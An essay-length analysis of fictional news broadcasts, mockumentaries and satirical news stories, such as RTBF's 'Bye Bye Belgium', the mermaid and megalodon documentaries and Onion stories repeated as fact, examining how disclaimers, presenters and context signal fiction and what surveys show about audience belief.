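The Belgian broadcaster RTBF put a caption on screen during a fictional news report, but only after half an hour. On 13 December 2006 it interrupted a current affairs programme on its main French-language channel to report that Flanders, the Dutch-speaking north of the country, was declaring independence. François de Brigode, who regularly read RTBF's news, presented the report from the real news studio. Well-known RTBF reporters joined him from the royal palace, the regional parliaments and elsewhere.

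Philippe Dutilleul, the journalist behind the project, wanted to shock the public into a debate about the country's future and had not wanted an early notice. According to Jäckel and Pauly (2009), in *Die Spaltung Belgiens als Fernsehfiktion*, RTBF's legal department objected to the project shortly before transmission, and Dutilleul reluctantly followed instructions to include some indication at the start that the programme was fiction. The table gives their account of the captions alongside their audience and telephone traffic figures.

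| Minute | On screen | Viewers and callers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Colour bars, then "Ceci n'est peut-être pas une fiction" ("This is perhaps not a fiction") for three seconds, then the news titles | 351,000 watching |
| About 3 | A reporter announces that Belgium has ceased to exist | |
| About 24 | No further notice so far | Landline calls 46% above a comparable Wednesday |
| 28 to 32 | The "perhaps" caption returns three times, for ten seconds each | |
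| 33 | "Ceci est une fiction" ("This is a fiction") appears and stays until the end | |
| About 40 | The permanent caption continues | Audience peaks at 670,000 |
| 94 | Paratroopers attack RTBF and its tower collapses | About 400,000 watching |

The opening caption lasted three seconds, during what looked like a technical fault, and Jäckel and Pauly think that most viewers overlooked it. Read literally, it suggested that the programme might be real. Viewers had to recognise the wording as a play on René Magritte's painting of a pipe with the legend "This is not a pipe" to suspect a fiction. Repeating the caption from minute 28 made it easier to notice but did not make its meaning clearer.

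By then people were checking for themselves. Between eight and nine o'clock, visits to RTBF's website tripled and visits to the site of the newspaper *Le Soir* quadrupled. Mobile calls were 50% above normal between 8.45 and 9 pm. RTBF had set up a call centre and gave its number several times during the programme. The centre received 31,368 calls and 21,338 text messages. The rise in calls before minute 28 shows that people were spreading the news when the only notice so far had lasted three seconds.

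Bernard Cools, a media researcher whom Jäckel and Pauly cite, attributes the later fall in the audience to viewers learning that the programme was fiction. The timing fits only loosely, because the audience kept growing for several minutes after the permanent caption appeared, if the reported times are right. Some of the new viewers may have tuned in because a friend had phoned about the end of Belgium, and they could see at once that it was fiction. Others may have tuned in to see the hoax everyone was talking about. A programme of more than an hour and a half would probably have lost some viewers anyway.

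A late notice also misses viewers who leave before it appears. Nearly 900,000 people watched for at least ten minutes, but no more than 670,000 were watching at any one time, so some 200,000 of them must have been absent at the peak. Any of them who left before minute 33 missed the clear caption.

Thirty-eight people complained to the CSA, the broadcasting regulator for French-speaking Belgium. The CSA's *Décision du 4 juillet 2007* (2007) rejected most of the charges, including one that RTBF had failed in its duty of objectivity. The CSA accepted that viewers might legitimately have been shocked, but gave weight to freedom of expression. It upheld one charge, that RTBF had broken its internal rule requiring fictional representations of real matters to be presented as fiction, so that confusion was reasonably prevented. RTBF's board had made this finding easier to reach by admitting, two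 days after the broadcast, that a much clearer notice should have appeared from the beginning. The CSA issued a warning and ordered RTBF to show and read out a statement of the breach for thirty seconds before the evening news, on three occasions.

### The 89 per cent

The best-known figure about "Bye Bye Belgium" is that 89% of viewers believed it. RTBF got this number from its own text-message poll, answered only by viewers who stayed for the studio debate after the programme. The poll left out viewers who saw through the report and switched off, and any who believed it and left to ring their families. Among those who stayed, people who had been thoroughly fooled had more reason to send a text than people who were indifferent to it. Nobody can tell how far these distortions cancel out, and Jäckel and Pauly say one can only speculate about how many viewers believed the story.

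By the end of the week, the figure was already being reported without these qualifications. Castle (2006), in *Revolution in Belgium?*, reported that 89% of "viewers polled" had believed the story at the start and that 6% were still convinced at the end. Jäckel and Pauly report that 5% believed it to the end and another 5% saw through it immediately. Castle's 89% and 6% and the 5% who saw through it immediately add up to exactly 100%, so they may have been separate answers. In that case, 95% would have believed the story at some point, not 89%.

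A few respondents claimed that they still believed Belgium had ended after "This is a fiction" had been on the screen for an hour. Some may have been joking, or may have meant something looser by "believed". Others may have been listening from another room and not seen the caption, although de Brigode said at least ten times from about minute 28 onwards that the report was fictional.

### Notices that kept coming back

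The American network NBC had repeated its disclaimers during a fictional newscast more than twenty years earlier. *Special Bulletin*, first shown on 20 March 1983, covered terrorists who threatened to set off a nuclear bomb at Charleston, South Carolina, unless the government disarmed a weapons facility. Shortly before the broadcast, The Christian Science Monitor's *NBC plans TV program with nuclear-terror realism* (1983) predicted that the film would probably not repeat the panic of 1938, because NBC had publicised it heavily and most Americans knew the real news anchors. The actors Ed Flanders and Kathryn Walker played the anchors in the film, according to GWonline's *Special Bulletin*.

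NBC's own stations in New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Cleveland and San Francisco nevertheless received 2,181 calls during and after the first showing. When NBC repeated the film in April 1984, again with disclaimers, the stations received 1,256 calls, according to UPI (1984). That is about two-fifths fewer, but the repeat may have had a smaller audience, and more people had already heard of the film.

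These totals also mix several kinds of caller, including some who were annoyed that NBC had shown the film again. More usefully, the Chicago station reported that about 100 people had asked whether the events were actually happening. They may not have taken the film for news, but the disclaimers had not settled the question for them by the time they rang. UPI also found a 25-year-old student in Chicago, Debra Pough, who had thought that "the whole thing was happening". No survey of the film's audience is known, so the calls give a minimum number of confused viewers but not the proportion of the audience who were confused.

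In Charleston itself, local people rang the NBC affiliate because worried relatives elsewhere had phoned them. A disclaimer on the relatives' screens could not reassure people in Charleston who were not watching. (Somebody in Dallas called the Coast Guard there and offered to help with the negotiations.)

The president of WTMJ, a Milwaukee station, refused to show *Special Bulletin* in 1983 because he feared viewers would think it was real. He agreed to show the repeat, but a tornado watch that evening forced the station to interrupt the film with several genuine weather bulletins. Viewers had to distinguish these from the film's fictional warnings about the bomb, and the station received 38 calls.

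On 30 October 1994, the anniversary of Welles's broadcast, CBS tried much the same thing with *Without Warning*, a film in which news coverage of asteroid impacts interrupts an ordinary thriller. CBS repeated its notices during the film, but it also cast a real journalist, Sander Vanocur, as the anchor, whereas NBC had used actors. No survey of either audience is known, so it is unclear how many people the CBS film misled or whether using a real journalist made a difference.

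### The newsreader and the caption

A familiar newsreader is a frame marker too, and normally a reliable one. Viewers who see the nightly newsreader in the usual studio have good reason to think they are watching the news. Jäckel and Pauly consider the original set and the usual presenter the main reasons why "Bye Bye Belgium" passed for a real bulletin. Barnett reasoned that if Parkinson was presenting *Ghostwatch*, it had to be genuine.

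Volk's script made further use of that trust. Parkinson played the sceptic, and he announced that the haunting was a hoax after one of the daughters had faked the noises. Viewers who relied on his judgement then had less reason to suspect the whole drama, since a fake programme seemed unlikely to expose a hoax within it. A writer's name on a title card is a weak sign of fiction by comparison.

RTBF had hoped to work with VRT, its Dutch-language counterpart. VRT's managers did not object to a fiction in principle, but they would not let their journalists appear in one. Several of Dutilleul's colleagues at RTBF also declined to take part.

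But the presenter can also deliver the notice. De Brigode's presence had made the report credible, and when he began telling viewers that the events were fictional, he confirmed what the caption said. His words may have been more effective than the caption, especially for anyone listening without watching. In Georgia, Kharazishvili stayed in character for the whole half-hour and left Koberidze to explain the fiction before and after it.

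Replacing the usual newsreader with an actor gives viewers one less reason to believe the broadcast is real, but only if they know who the usual newsreader is. A student who didn't know NBC's anchors might see nothing odd about Ed Flanders reading the news.

Damage to a broadcaster's reputation from presenting fiction as news is harder to establish than critics assumed. Davis's account of fabricated frames suggests that such damage should occur. Trust in Imedi fell from 42% in 2009 to 33% in 2011, according to survey results reported by DFWatch, but much else happened in Georgian politics in those two years, so the fall may have had other causes. RTBF's news gained viewers in early 2007, but people may watch a channel that they trust less, so the gain does not show that they had forgiven it.

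### Holding everything else still

Some 62% of Imedi's viewers learned that the report was fiction only after it ended, whereas 5% or 6% in the RTBF poll believed to the end. RTBF's permanent caption may not explain the difference. CRRC interviewed a sample of the public a year later, while RTBF counted texts from people who were still watching. Georgians had also recently fought a war with the country that invades in the story. And Imedi's report lasted only thirty minutes, by which point viewers of "Bye Bye Belgium" had not seen a clear caption either. Had RTBF stopped there, its figure for belief at the end might have been much closer to Imedi's.

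The change within "Bye Bye Belgium" is a fairer test of a caption, because the presenter, the subject and the channel were the same before and after minute 33. Most of the people who texted that they had believed the report also indicated that they had stopped believing it before the end, so the bias in who took part cannot easily explain the shift. But other things also helped viewers realise that the report was fiction. De Brigode was now calling it fictional, relatives and websites had had half an hour to answer questions, and the story was getting harder to believe. Nobody has a record of the minute at which each viewer stopped believing, though such a record might separate these causes.

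Comparing the programmes therefore provides only weak evidence of how much belief a particular timing prevents, but it does support two narrower conclusions. Imedi viewers who missed the introduction could not benefit from it, whatever they thought of Russia or the channel, while a permanent caption would at least have been on screen when they were watching. The calls to the Chicago station show that repeating a notice does not convince everyone that a programme is fiction, even when actors read the news.

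To measure the effect of timing itself, researchers would have to show the same bulletin to randomly chosen groups, some with an opening notice and others with a caption throughout. Half of each group would start watching five minutes in. Researchers should run the test once with a familiar newsreader and once with an unfamiliar actor, because viewers who would believe a caption over a stranger may not believe it over someone they have trusted for years.

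## Do odd content, familiar style and end credits give a mockumentary away?

RTBF eventually put "This is a fiction" on the screen. Many mockumentary makers either never use such a plain notice or save it for the last few seconds. They count on viewers to see that the story is too silly to be true, to recognise a spoof by its style or its place in the schedule, or to read the closing credits.

### A bumper spaghetti harvest

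On 1 April 1957 the BBC's current affairs programme *Panorama* showed a family in Ticino, in southern Switzerland, picking spaghetti from trees. The three-minute report attributed the heavy crop to a mild winter and the near-disappearance of the spaghetti weevil, and described the breeding needed to grow strands of the perfect length. The cameraman, Charles de Jaeger, got the idea from a teacher who had told his class they were stupid enough to believe that spaghetti grew on trees.

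Viewers had two clues, the date and the absurdity of a spaghetti crop. But the narrator, *Panorama*'s presenter Richard Dimbleby, was one of the most respected broadcasters in Britain, which made the report more believable. The programme's editor, Michael Peacock, recalled in 2014 that Dimbleby knew they were using his authority to make the joke work. Many people then contacted the BBC to ask how to grow spaghetti, although some may have been joking back.

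An absurd detail can give a fiction away only if it contradicts something the viewer already knows, such as that pasta is made from dough. Spaghetti was still unfamiliar to much of Britain in 1957, and someone who had never seen it had no more reason to doubt a spaghetti tree than to doubt that tapioca comes from a root.

Viewers who find a claim odd can still believe it if they trust the source enough. Suppose a viewer gives spaghetti trees a 1 in 100 chance of existing, and thinks *Panorama* is 1,000 times likelier to report such a harvest if it is real than if it is not. The odds start at 99 to 1 against, and multiplying by 1,000 makes them about 10 to 1 in favour, so the viewer believes a story that seemed unlikely. A cook who gives the trees a one in a million chance still ends up at about 1,000 to 1 against. Remembering that it is April Fools' Day helps because it lowers trust in the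 programme. If the first viewer then thinks the report is only 10 times likelier if the harvest is real, the odds are about 10 to 1 against.

### April Fools' Day in June

Anglia Television planned to show *Alternative 3*, a 52-minute film, on 1 April 1977, but did not broadcast it until 20 June, so viewers no longer had April Fools' Day as a clue that it was fiction. It began as an investigation into missing scientists and uncovered a secret plan to settle the Moon and Mars before climate change made the Earth uninhabitable. Tim Brinton, a former newsreader, presented it.

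*Alternative 3* named its actors in the closing credits, but it still attracted people interested in fringe ideas, who kept speculating about it long afterwards. Implausibility is a particularly poor sign that a conspiracy story is fiction. Viewers who wonder why they have never heard of a Mars colony already have the film's explanation that powerful people have hidden it.

Airing a hoax on April Fools' Day also doesn't alert people who see only the recording later. Someone who comes across the spaghetti harvest in August sees the trees and hears Dimbleby, but doesn't have the date that was supposed to show the report was a joke.

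### A lost genius in the drama slot

*Forgotten Silver*, which Television New Zealand showed on 29 October 1995, relied more on its place in the schedule, a Sunday slot normally reserved for one-off dramas. The film itself took the form of a documentary, in which the director Peter Jackson said he had found the lost films of Colin McKenzie, a forgotten New Zealander who had accidentally invented the tracking shot and the close-up, and had made sound and colour films years before anyone else. Jackson and his co-director, Costa Botes, appeared as themselves, as did the actor Sam Neill, the critic Leonard Maltin and the producer Harvey Weinstein.

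Some of the film's evidence was very funny. As proof that a New Zealander had flown before the Wright brothers, it enlarged the date on a newspaper in a bystander's pocket. But the joke depends on knowing how much detail an old film can hold, and some people do believe that a real inventor, Richard Pearse, flew first. The *New Zealand Listener*, a weekly magazine, had also treated McKenzie's rediscovery as genuine in an earlier article.

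The slot was a weak marker for much the same reason as the fiction slot that RAI gave to *Amnèsia*. Viewers had to know what the channel usually showed at that hour, and then give that more weight than an hour of archive film and interviews. The letters that followed included congratulations from people who enjoyed the trick, sometimes after falling for it, and fury from people who felt betrayed. New Zealanders who had spent an evening being proud of McKenzie stood to lose that pride as well as a mistaken belief about film history. Like the letters about Welles's play, these letters do not show how common each reaction was.

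### Parody, critique and deconstruction

The media scholars Jane Roscoe and Craig Hight studied the reception of *Forgotten Silver*. Their book *Faking It* (2001) sorts mockumentaries into three degrees, based on how a film treats the documentary form and what it requires of its audience.

- **Parody** borrows the form affectionately to make fun of something else. *This Is Spinal Tap* (1984) follows a fading heavy metal band on tour, and its target is rock music.
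- **Critique** satirises its subject while also raising doubts about the media that cover it. *Bob Roberts* (1992) does this with the campaign of a folk-singing conservative candidate for the US Senate. Roscoe and Hight discuss hoaxes such as *Forgotten Silver* under this degree.
- **Deconstruction** attacks the idea that a documentary can be trusted to record the truth. In *Man Bites Dog* (1992), a crew filming a serial killer begins to help him.

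Parody works only if the audience recognizes that the documentary is fictional. A viewer who thinks Spinal Tap is a real band will miss nearly every joke. Deconstruction depends on the same recognition, because a viewer who thinks the film crew in *Man Bites Dog* is real will be horrified by those particular people and may draw no conclusion about documentaries.

A hoax needs some of its audience to believe it for a while, but its criticism of the media takes effect only when they find out it is fiction. The disclosure is therefore part of the work, and anyone who misses it goes on believing the false story and misses the criticism. The *Forgotten Silver* hoax was disclosed in the press within days.

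### Mermaids and government scientists

On 27 May 2012 the American cable channel Animal Planet showed *Mermaids: The Body Found*, a film that does not fit any of these degrees well. The Los Angeles Times' *TV Skeptic* column (2012) complained that it "doesn't mock anything". In the film, actors playing scientists from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US ocean agency, described finding the remains of a mermaid inside a shark and accused the Navy of covering it up. Viewers could enjoy the film without knowing it was fiction, and it was arguably more exciting for those who believed it.

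Mermaids are at least as implausible as spaghetti trees, but the film surrounded them with claims that viewers could check. For example, naval sonar has been linked to whale strandings, and a viewer who looked that up might then have trusted the rest of the film more. In a comment on the *Mermaids* post at Southern Fried Science, a blog by marine scientists, a teacher who had shown the film to a marine mammal class said some of its sonar material was fairly close to the real science, if dated.

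Before the film aired, Animal Planet gave its clearest fiction label to journalists, in a note to editors at the top of a press release. The note described the film as "science fiction based on some real events and scientific theory". Further down, the release promoted it as "so compelling with evidence and so credible" that audiences could watch it again the next day. Viewers instead saw opening text that introduced the scientists as "speaking on camera for the first time", according to Skeptic's *A Look Back at Discovery's Mermaids Hoaxes* (2015).

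Another caption made the program more misleading. Black (2012), in *Mermaids Embodies the Rotting Carcass of Science TV*, noticed the words "Dramatic Re-Enactment" at the bottom of some scenes. This looks like a fiction label but means nearly the opposite, since only something that happened can be re-enacted. It also suggested that scenes without it, including the interviews, were genuine.

In an argument under the Southern Fried Science post, Andrew Thaler, one of the blog's marine scientists, told readers that an actor called Andre Weideman had played the main scientist, "Dr. Paul Robertson". A commenter objected that Weideman appeared only in the re-enactments and told Thaler to look it up before calling the interviewed man an actor. The commenter was right about Weideman but mistakenly believed that Robertson was a real person. Skeptic later tracked down the man in the interviews, Dave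 Evans, who worked in the Canadian video game industry.

### Who noticed

Viewers who saw through these programmes often did so because of something they happened to know. A native German speaker who commented on Channel Guide Magazine's *Animal Planet spins tale of "Mermaids"* (2012) became suspicious when a supposedly German witness used phrases translated word for word from English, which most of the American audience could not have noticed.

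The Discovery Channel, Animal Planet's sister network, opened its annual Shark Week on 4 August 2013 with *Megalodon: The Monster Shark Lives*. In the film, scientists hunt a surviving megalodon, a giant shark that died out about two million years ago, after it sinks a boat off Cape Town. Gawker's review, *Shark Week Opens With Fake Megalodon Documentary*, points out different clues that the film is fiction: the sinking supposedly happened on 5 April 2013 but had made no news, television would hardly show the victims' last moments so freely, and four months was very little time to make a two-hour documentary. Viewers can spot these clues without knowing about sharks, but they need a good sense of how news and television work, which many viewers, especially children, lack.

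### Sixty-four words about a shark

Both channels disclosed something in the closing moments. The table puts the key wording beside the audience for each programme. The figures come from Animal Planet's *Monster Week's Mermaids* release (2012), a second release by Animal Planet (2013) and, for the shark, Wilcox, in *Discovery's Megalodon Defense?*

| Programme | Audience | Wording at the end |
|---|---|---|
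| *Mermaids: The Body Found*, May 2012 | 1.96 million, and 1.46 million for a late-night repeat | "certain events in this film are fictional" |
| *Mermaids: The New Evidence*, May 2013 | 3.6 million | the same |
| *Megalodon: The Monster Shark Lives*, August 2013 | 4.8 million | "certain events and characters in this film have been dramatized" |

The mermaid film's disclaimer includes the word "fictional", but it refers only to "certain events", so viewers have to guess which ones. ABC7 Chicago's *Mermaid hoax show gets Animal Planet highest ratings* (2013) reports that the same sentence went on to state that Navy sonar had been directly implicated in whale beachings. A viewer could easily conclude that the film had invented a few conversations and that the mermaids were real. *Mermaids Return From the Depths of TV's Chum Bucket* (Black, 2013) reproduces a further notice, which denied any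 affiliation with the people and organisations depicted and called resemblances to actual persons coincidental. Films based on true stories often carry much the same legal text.

*Megalodon* had an even weaker notice. Wilcox, a marine biologist, objects that "dramatized" only means acted out, and would apply equally to a drama about a real person such as Abraham Lincoln. The notice also contained the claim that sightings of the shark "continue to this day", which would have given even a viewer who read every word a new reason to believe in it.

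Few viewers can have read the whole notice. It had about 64 words, which would take around sixteen seconds to read at four words a second. There is no record of exactly how long it stayed on screen, but Gawker calls it too fast to read. One viewer of the second mermaid film had to pause it to read the disclaimers and "immediately started cussing", according to a comment at Southern Fried Science. Another commenter had watched with a child and had to explain a day later that they had been lied to.

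Accounts differ on where the *Megalodon* notice appeared. Business Insider describes brief text at the start about dramatised scenes, whereas Gawker and others place the notice at the end, so Discovery may have changed it between showings. A commenter at Southern Fried Science remembered the Canadian Discovery Channel announcing after every commercial break that the programme was fiction. If that is right, Canadian and American audiences saw the same film with very different markers, and a survey in both countries could have helped show whether the markers worked.

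### The megalodon poll

Discovery asked visitors to its website whether megalodon still existed. In *Shark Week Jumps The Shark*, Wilcox took the result to mean that more than 70% of the viewing public had fallen for the film. Time reported that 79% of respondents thought the shark was alive and 27% thought it was extinct. These figures add up to 106%, so they may have been recorded at different times, or one may be a misprint.

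The statistician Thomas Lumley (2013), in *Bogus poll on bogus shark documentary*, dismissed the poll as bogus. Like RTBF's text-message vote, it counted only people who chose to take part, and they could vote as a joke or without having watched. It also did not measure what anyone believed beforehand, so it cannot show that the film changed anyone's mind.

Discovery later altered the poll. According to Wilcox, almost a third of respondents to the new version were completely convinced that megalodon was still out there, and another 47% thought it possible. Together these come to roughly the 79% that Time had reported, so most of the apparent believers may have been people who would not rule it out. That is still a poor result for a channel that called itself the world's leading non-fiction media company, but it is far from four in five viewers being fooled.

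### The broadcasters' defence

Fox News' *Discovery Channel defends its decision to air dramatized Megalodon* reports that a Discovery representative responded to angry viewers by pointing out that the programme had included a disclaimer. The network's spokesperson, Laurie Goldberg, went further and said the network had disclosed its storytelling device "throughout the program". The American accounts describe a single brief notice, which contradicts her unless she counted the implausible scenes as disclosure.

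Michael Sorensen, the executive producer of Shark Week, defended the subject by calling megalodon's survival one of the most debated questions about sharks and adding that 95% of the ocean was unexplored. Wilcox asked six scientists who studied living or fossil sharks or related marine science, and none knew of any such debate. One of them, David Kerstetter, explained why the unexplored ocean doesn't make survival plausible. A shark that large would need more food than the cold depths could supply, and near the surface somebody would have seen or caught it. Daniel Holstein added that megalodon gave birth in shallow coastal water.

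Charlie Foley, who created the mermaid films, offered a better argument. Before the first broadcast, he told Channel Guide Magazine that he wanted people to suspend disbelief and get lost in a world where mermaids could be real. Fiction does this all the time, and realism often helps. But viewers who take the film for a documentary have no disbelief to suspend. In Goffman's terms, Foley was defending a keying, while part of his audience was watching a fabrication. He knew this was happening. According to Skeptic, when CNN asked whether viewers had thought the film was real, he replied that a fair number thought it possible and that he was "very flattered".

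Foley's own earlier work suggests that the channels could have been candid without losing viewers. *Dragons: A Fantasy Made Real* mixed biology and invention in a similar way, with the word "fantasy" in its title, and drew 2.8 million viewers. According to Animal Planet, this was the record that the second mermaid film beat. The premiere of the first mermaid film, with its disclaimer in the credits, had drawn almost a million fewer than *Dragons*. The two were broadcast years apart, so this is not a fair test of titles, but an honest title evidently did not keep *Dragons* from drawing a large audience.

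### Measuring the damage

On 27 June 2012, a month after the first film, the US government agency NOAA published *Are mermaids real?*, which states that "no evidence of aquatic humanoids has ever been found". In Live Science's *Mermaids Don't Exist, NOAA Website Notes*, NOAA spokesperson Keeley Belva said the agency had received a few questions about mermaids and thought a post would be a fun way to draw people to its website. Writers nevertheless often cite the page as proof that the film deceived many people.

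Scientists who campaigned against the programmes describe something more serious. The open letter *Dear Rich Ross, new President of the Discovery Channel*, on Southern Fried Science, says that scientists received threats and that agencies had so many angry calls that they had to issue statements. The letter covers several programmes over several years, so it may not conflict with Belva's recollection. Neither account gives the number of calls.

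The fullest analysis is *Fish tales* (2015), a paper by Thaler and the shark researcher David Shiffman that presents a case study of how scientists can respond to fake documentaries. According to the Oceanbites summary, *A scientist's guide to addressing fake science*, the programmes confused people because they looked real, came from a credible network and mixed genuine science with invention. Thaler and Shiffman were especially concerned about distrust of NOAA, which also informs the public about climate change. They and their colleagues learned to publish corrections during or even before a broadcast, with headlines that matched what a puzzled viewer would type into a search engine. These corrections in effect supply the fiction label that the programme lacks, but they reach only people who are already suspicious enough to search.

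Their evidence of success is that online mentions of Shark Week fell and grew more negative, that it lost about nine million viewers between 2013 and 2014, and that Discovery's new leadership gave up such programmes in 2015, citing public opposition. The last point is the most persuasive. The loss of viewers is weaker evidence, because 2013 was a record year and audiences commonly fall after one. None of this shows what viewers believed about mermaids, sharks or NOAA, so the harm to public understanding remains plausible but unmeasured. *The Society for Conservation Biology Marine Section criticises fakumenaries* (Cosentino, 2014) gives a figure of more than 32 million viewers for these programmes, but that figure measures exposure and probably counts many people more than once.

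### Why few people believe in Spinal Tap

*This Is Spinal Tap* and *The Office* use the same unsteady cameras and earnest interviews as the mermaid films, yet few people take them for fact. Latin Post's *'Mermaids' Hoax on Animal Planet* (2013) points out that nobody promoted them as science or evidence. Viewers can also recognize a comedy more easily when it airs on a channel that shows comedies and its publicity names comedians.

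The jokes also help viewers recognise a mockumentary as fiction. They come every minute or so, which means that people who tune in late don't wait long for one. Most viewers have the everyday knowledge needed to get them, so absurd behaviour protects viewers from being fooled far better than absurd claims about nature or history. Anyone who has had a boss can tell that the one in *The Office* is a caricature, but recognising a bad argument about marine biology requires some knowledge of the subject.

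An outlandish premise is not enough without these other signs. In *The Real Megalodon* (Than, 2013), the shark expert Peter Klimley said that nobody would take *Sharknado*, a disaster film about flying sharks, seriously, but that people might believe *Megalodon*. Shiffman said in the same article that he would probably have loved *Megalodon* on the Syfy Channel, which shows science fiction, but he worried that on Discovery it would lead people to demand that sharks be killed for public safety.

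Even *Spinal Tap* fooled a few people. Its director, Rob Reiner, has recalled being asked after early screenings why he had not chosen a better-known band. The mistake did these viewers little harm. The actors recorded music as the band, so anyone who looked for its records would eventually have found some.

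## What happens when satire is read away from its source?

Viewers of a mockumentary have an hour or more to notice that it is fiction, but readers of a satirical news story may have only a headline, so they depend heavily on knowing who published it. In 2019 The Onion, the best-known satirical newspaper in the United States, ran a story in which John Bolton, then the president's national security adviser, described an attack on two Saudi oil tankers as "an attack on all Americans". Garrett, Bond and Poulsen, communication researchers at Ohio State University, use it in *Too many people think satirical news is real* (2019) as an example of a story that may sound plausible until the reader learns where it appeared. Bolton was known for wanting a hard line on Iran, and the quotation only slightly exaggerates what he might have said.

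Visitors to The Onion's website would find the Bolton story among dozens of obvious jokes. If one of them shared the link on Facebook, friends would see the headline, a photograph and the site's address in small letters, perhaps between holiday pictures and a real news report. A screenshot of the headline might leave out the address. Anyone who then told a colleague what Bolton had supposedly said would pass on only the claim. This could all happen without anyone lying, and the person who first shared the link may have assumed that everyone knew The Onion.

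Even when a story still carries the site's name, readers have to know that the name belongs to a satirical site. Nothing in the words "The Onion" indicates a joke, and the name of The Babylon Bee, a conservative satirical site, resembles those of real Californian newspapers such as the *Sacramento Bee*. Satirical sites also tend to copy the look and tone of news sites, as Garrett and colleagues point out, and readers need to know something about the issue to see what is exaggerated.

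### Repeated as news

In September 2012 Iran's Fars News Agency reported a Gallup poll in which most rural white Americans said they would rather vote for the Iranian president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, than for Barack Obama. The Onion had made up the poll a few days earlier. Fars copied the story almost word for word without crediting The Onion, but cut a passage that described Ahmadinejad as a Holocaust denier. Whoever cut it had evidently read the text with some care and still took it for news. Fars's readers had even less chance of spotting the joke, because the story now carried a news agency's name instead of The Onion's. The agency later apologised, but maintained that a real poll would show that most Americans preferred an outsider to Obama.

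Two months later the website of *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, reported that The Onion had named the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un the sexiest man alive, and added a slideshow of 55 photographs. The report credited The Onion, but this could help only readers who already knew that The Onion was satirical.

People who share a satirical outlet's country and language can also mistake its stories for news. In February 2012 John Fleming, a Republican congressman from Louisiana, shared an Onion story on Facebook about an eight-billion-dollar "Abortionplex", and commented on abortion "by the wholesale". The article said the building had a nightclub and a ten-screen cinema, details that someone who read only the headline would have missed. Fleming strongly opposed abortion, so a story about an enormous abortion centre may have seemed less far-fetched to him than to most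 people.

On 16 October 2020, President Donald Trump shared a Babylon Bee story claiming that Twitter had shut down its entire network to stop bad news about Joe Biden, and remarked that this had never been done in history. Twitter had suffered an outage the evening before and had just blocked links to a newspaper story about Biden's son, which made the joke more plausible than it would have been a week earlier. It is unclear whether Trump believed the story or recognised the satire and liked its point.

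Such cases show that intelligent people with staff can miss a satirical source. An online community collects and ridicules posts by people taken in by The Onion, according to the version of the article republished by the fact-checking site Snopes (2019). Like complaints about a broadcast, these examples don't show how often people make the mistake.

### Twelve rounds of questions

Garrett, Bond and Poulsen tried to measure how many people believe false political stories. Every two weeks they picked ten that were being shared widely on social media, and asked a representative panel of just over 800 Americans whether claims based on them were true. Of the 120 falsehoods they covered, 23 came from The Babylon Bee and nine from The Onion, so these two satirical sites supplied more than a quarter of the total.

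The researchers counted people as believing a claim only if they called it "definitely true". At least 15% of Republicans did so for eight of the 23 claims from The Babylon Bee, including one based on invented quotations from Ilhan Omar, a Democratic congresswoman. Democrats more often believed claims from The Onion. Almost one in eight Democrats were certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law. People in both parties tended to believe stories that made their opponents look bad.

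These low percentages suggest that most Americans did not confidently believe the typical satirical story, even among stories chosen because they had spread widely.

But the surveys measured whether people believed a claim, not whether an article had fooled them. Respondents who had never seen the Conway story could still have thought it sounded like her. Others may have answered "definitely true" to express their dislike. To isolate the satire's effect, the researchers would have needed to ask about equally plausible claims that nobody had published. If 10% of Democrats had been certain of an unpublished claim about Conway, the article could have added very little.

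The surveys do quite closely resemble the common situation of hearing a claim from somebody who doesn't mention the source. A respondent who had read the original on The Onion's site might remember that it was a joke. Someone who knew only the claim had to judge it by its plausibility and their opinion of the politician.

Even when the source of satire is clear, viewers may recognise it as comedy but misjudge what the comedian believes. In *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 people a clip from *The Colbert Report*, in which the comedian Stephen Colbert played a conservative television pundit. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to think that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what he said. Everybody could see who was speaking, and both groups found him about equally funny.

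### A warning from the joker

The columnist David French thought such worries overblown. When Snopes fact-checked a Babylon Bee story in July 2019, he called the story "obvious satire. Obvious", as Ohio State News recounts. Satirists also had a practical reason to dislike fact-checks. In 2018, Snopes rated a Babylon Bee story about CNN buying an industrial washing machine to spin the news as false. Facebook then warned the Bee that it could lose reach and advertising income, before admitting that it should not have applied its rules this way. Replying to the 2019 survey, the Washington Examiner complained that Snopes's campaign had already hurt the Bee's traffic and could do so again.

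Rating a satirical story "false" is correct about whether the event happened, but it wrongly implies that the writer was trying to report news. *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (Garrett and Poulsen, 2019) tested an alternative, a notice that the publisher described itself as a source of humour, alongside warnings from fact-checkers and from other users. The notice is close to a fiction label, with the advantage that it gives a reason why the story is untrue.

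The first experiment had 218 participants. The researchers began by asking about their beliefs, to identify who was already inclined to accept a claim. Later they showed the participants inaccurate political posts in the style of Facebook, with one of the warnings or none, and asked whether they believed the posts and would share them. The humour notice reduced both belief and willingness to share, most of all among people predisposed to believe the post. Neither of the other warnings had a detectable benefit. A second experiment with 610 people gave the same pattern.

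The humour notice worked best on the people most inclined to disagree with it, which is unusual for a warning. Garrett suspects it helped to explain why the false claim was made, since people who are told only that a claim is false are left wondering why anyone made it. Who gives the warning may also matter, because a fact-checker can seem to be taking sides, whereas a publisher who admits to joking has little to gain from lying about it. Participants reacted less defensively to the humour notice and thought better of the labelling system that used it. The second experiment included a first test of these explanations but did not settle which was right.

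The failure of the other two warnings deserves less weight. If the first experiment divided its participants evenly among three warnings and an unlabelled version, each group had about 55 people. An experiment of that size would probably miss any effect smaller than half a standard deviation, and even a modest effect would be useful across millions of readers. Martel and Rand reviewed the wider research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* (2023) and concluded that warnings generally reduce belief in false posts and the sharing of them. The evidence suggests that the humour notice beat the alternatives and that fact-checkers' labels may also have some effect.

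The experiments also showed the label right beside the post to people who had agreed to answer questions about it. Somebody scrolling past a hundred posts may never notice it. A dishonest publisher could also use the label as an excuse, calling a lie satire after being caught.

### "[Satire]"

Facebook had tried something similar in the summer of 2014, when it put "[Satire]" in front of some headlines from The Onion. The company said users had asked for a clearer way to tell satirical articles from others.

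Facebook put the tag on satirical headlines in the box of related articles that appeared beneath an Onion story after a user clicked on it and returned to the feed. It did not tag the original post, so people who read a friend's post and scrolled on without visiting The Onion saw no warning. Facebook described the trial as a small test and never published results, so nobody outside the company can say whether fewer users were fooled.

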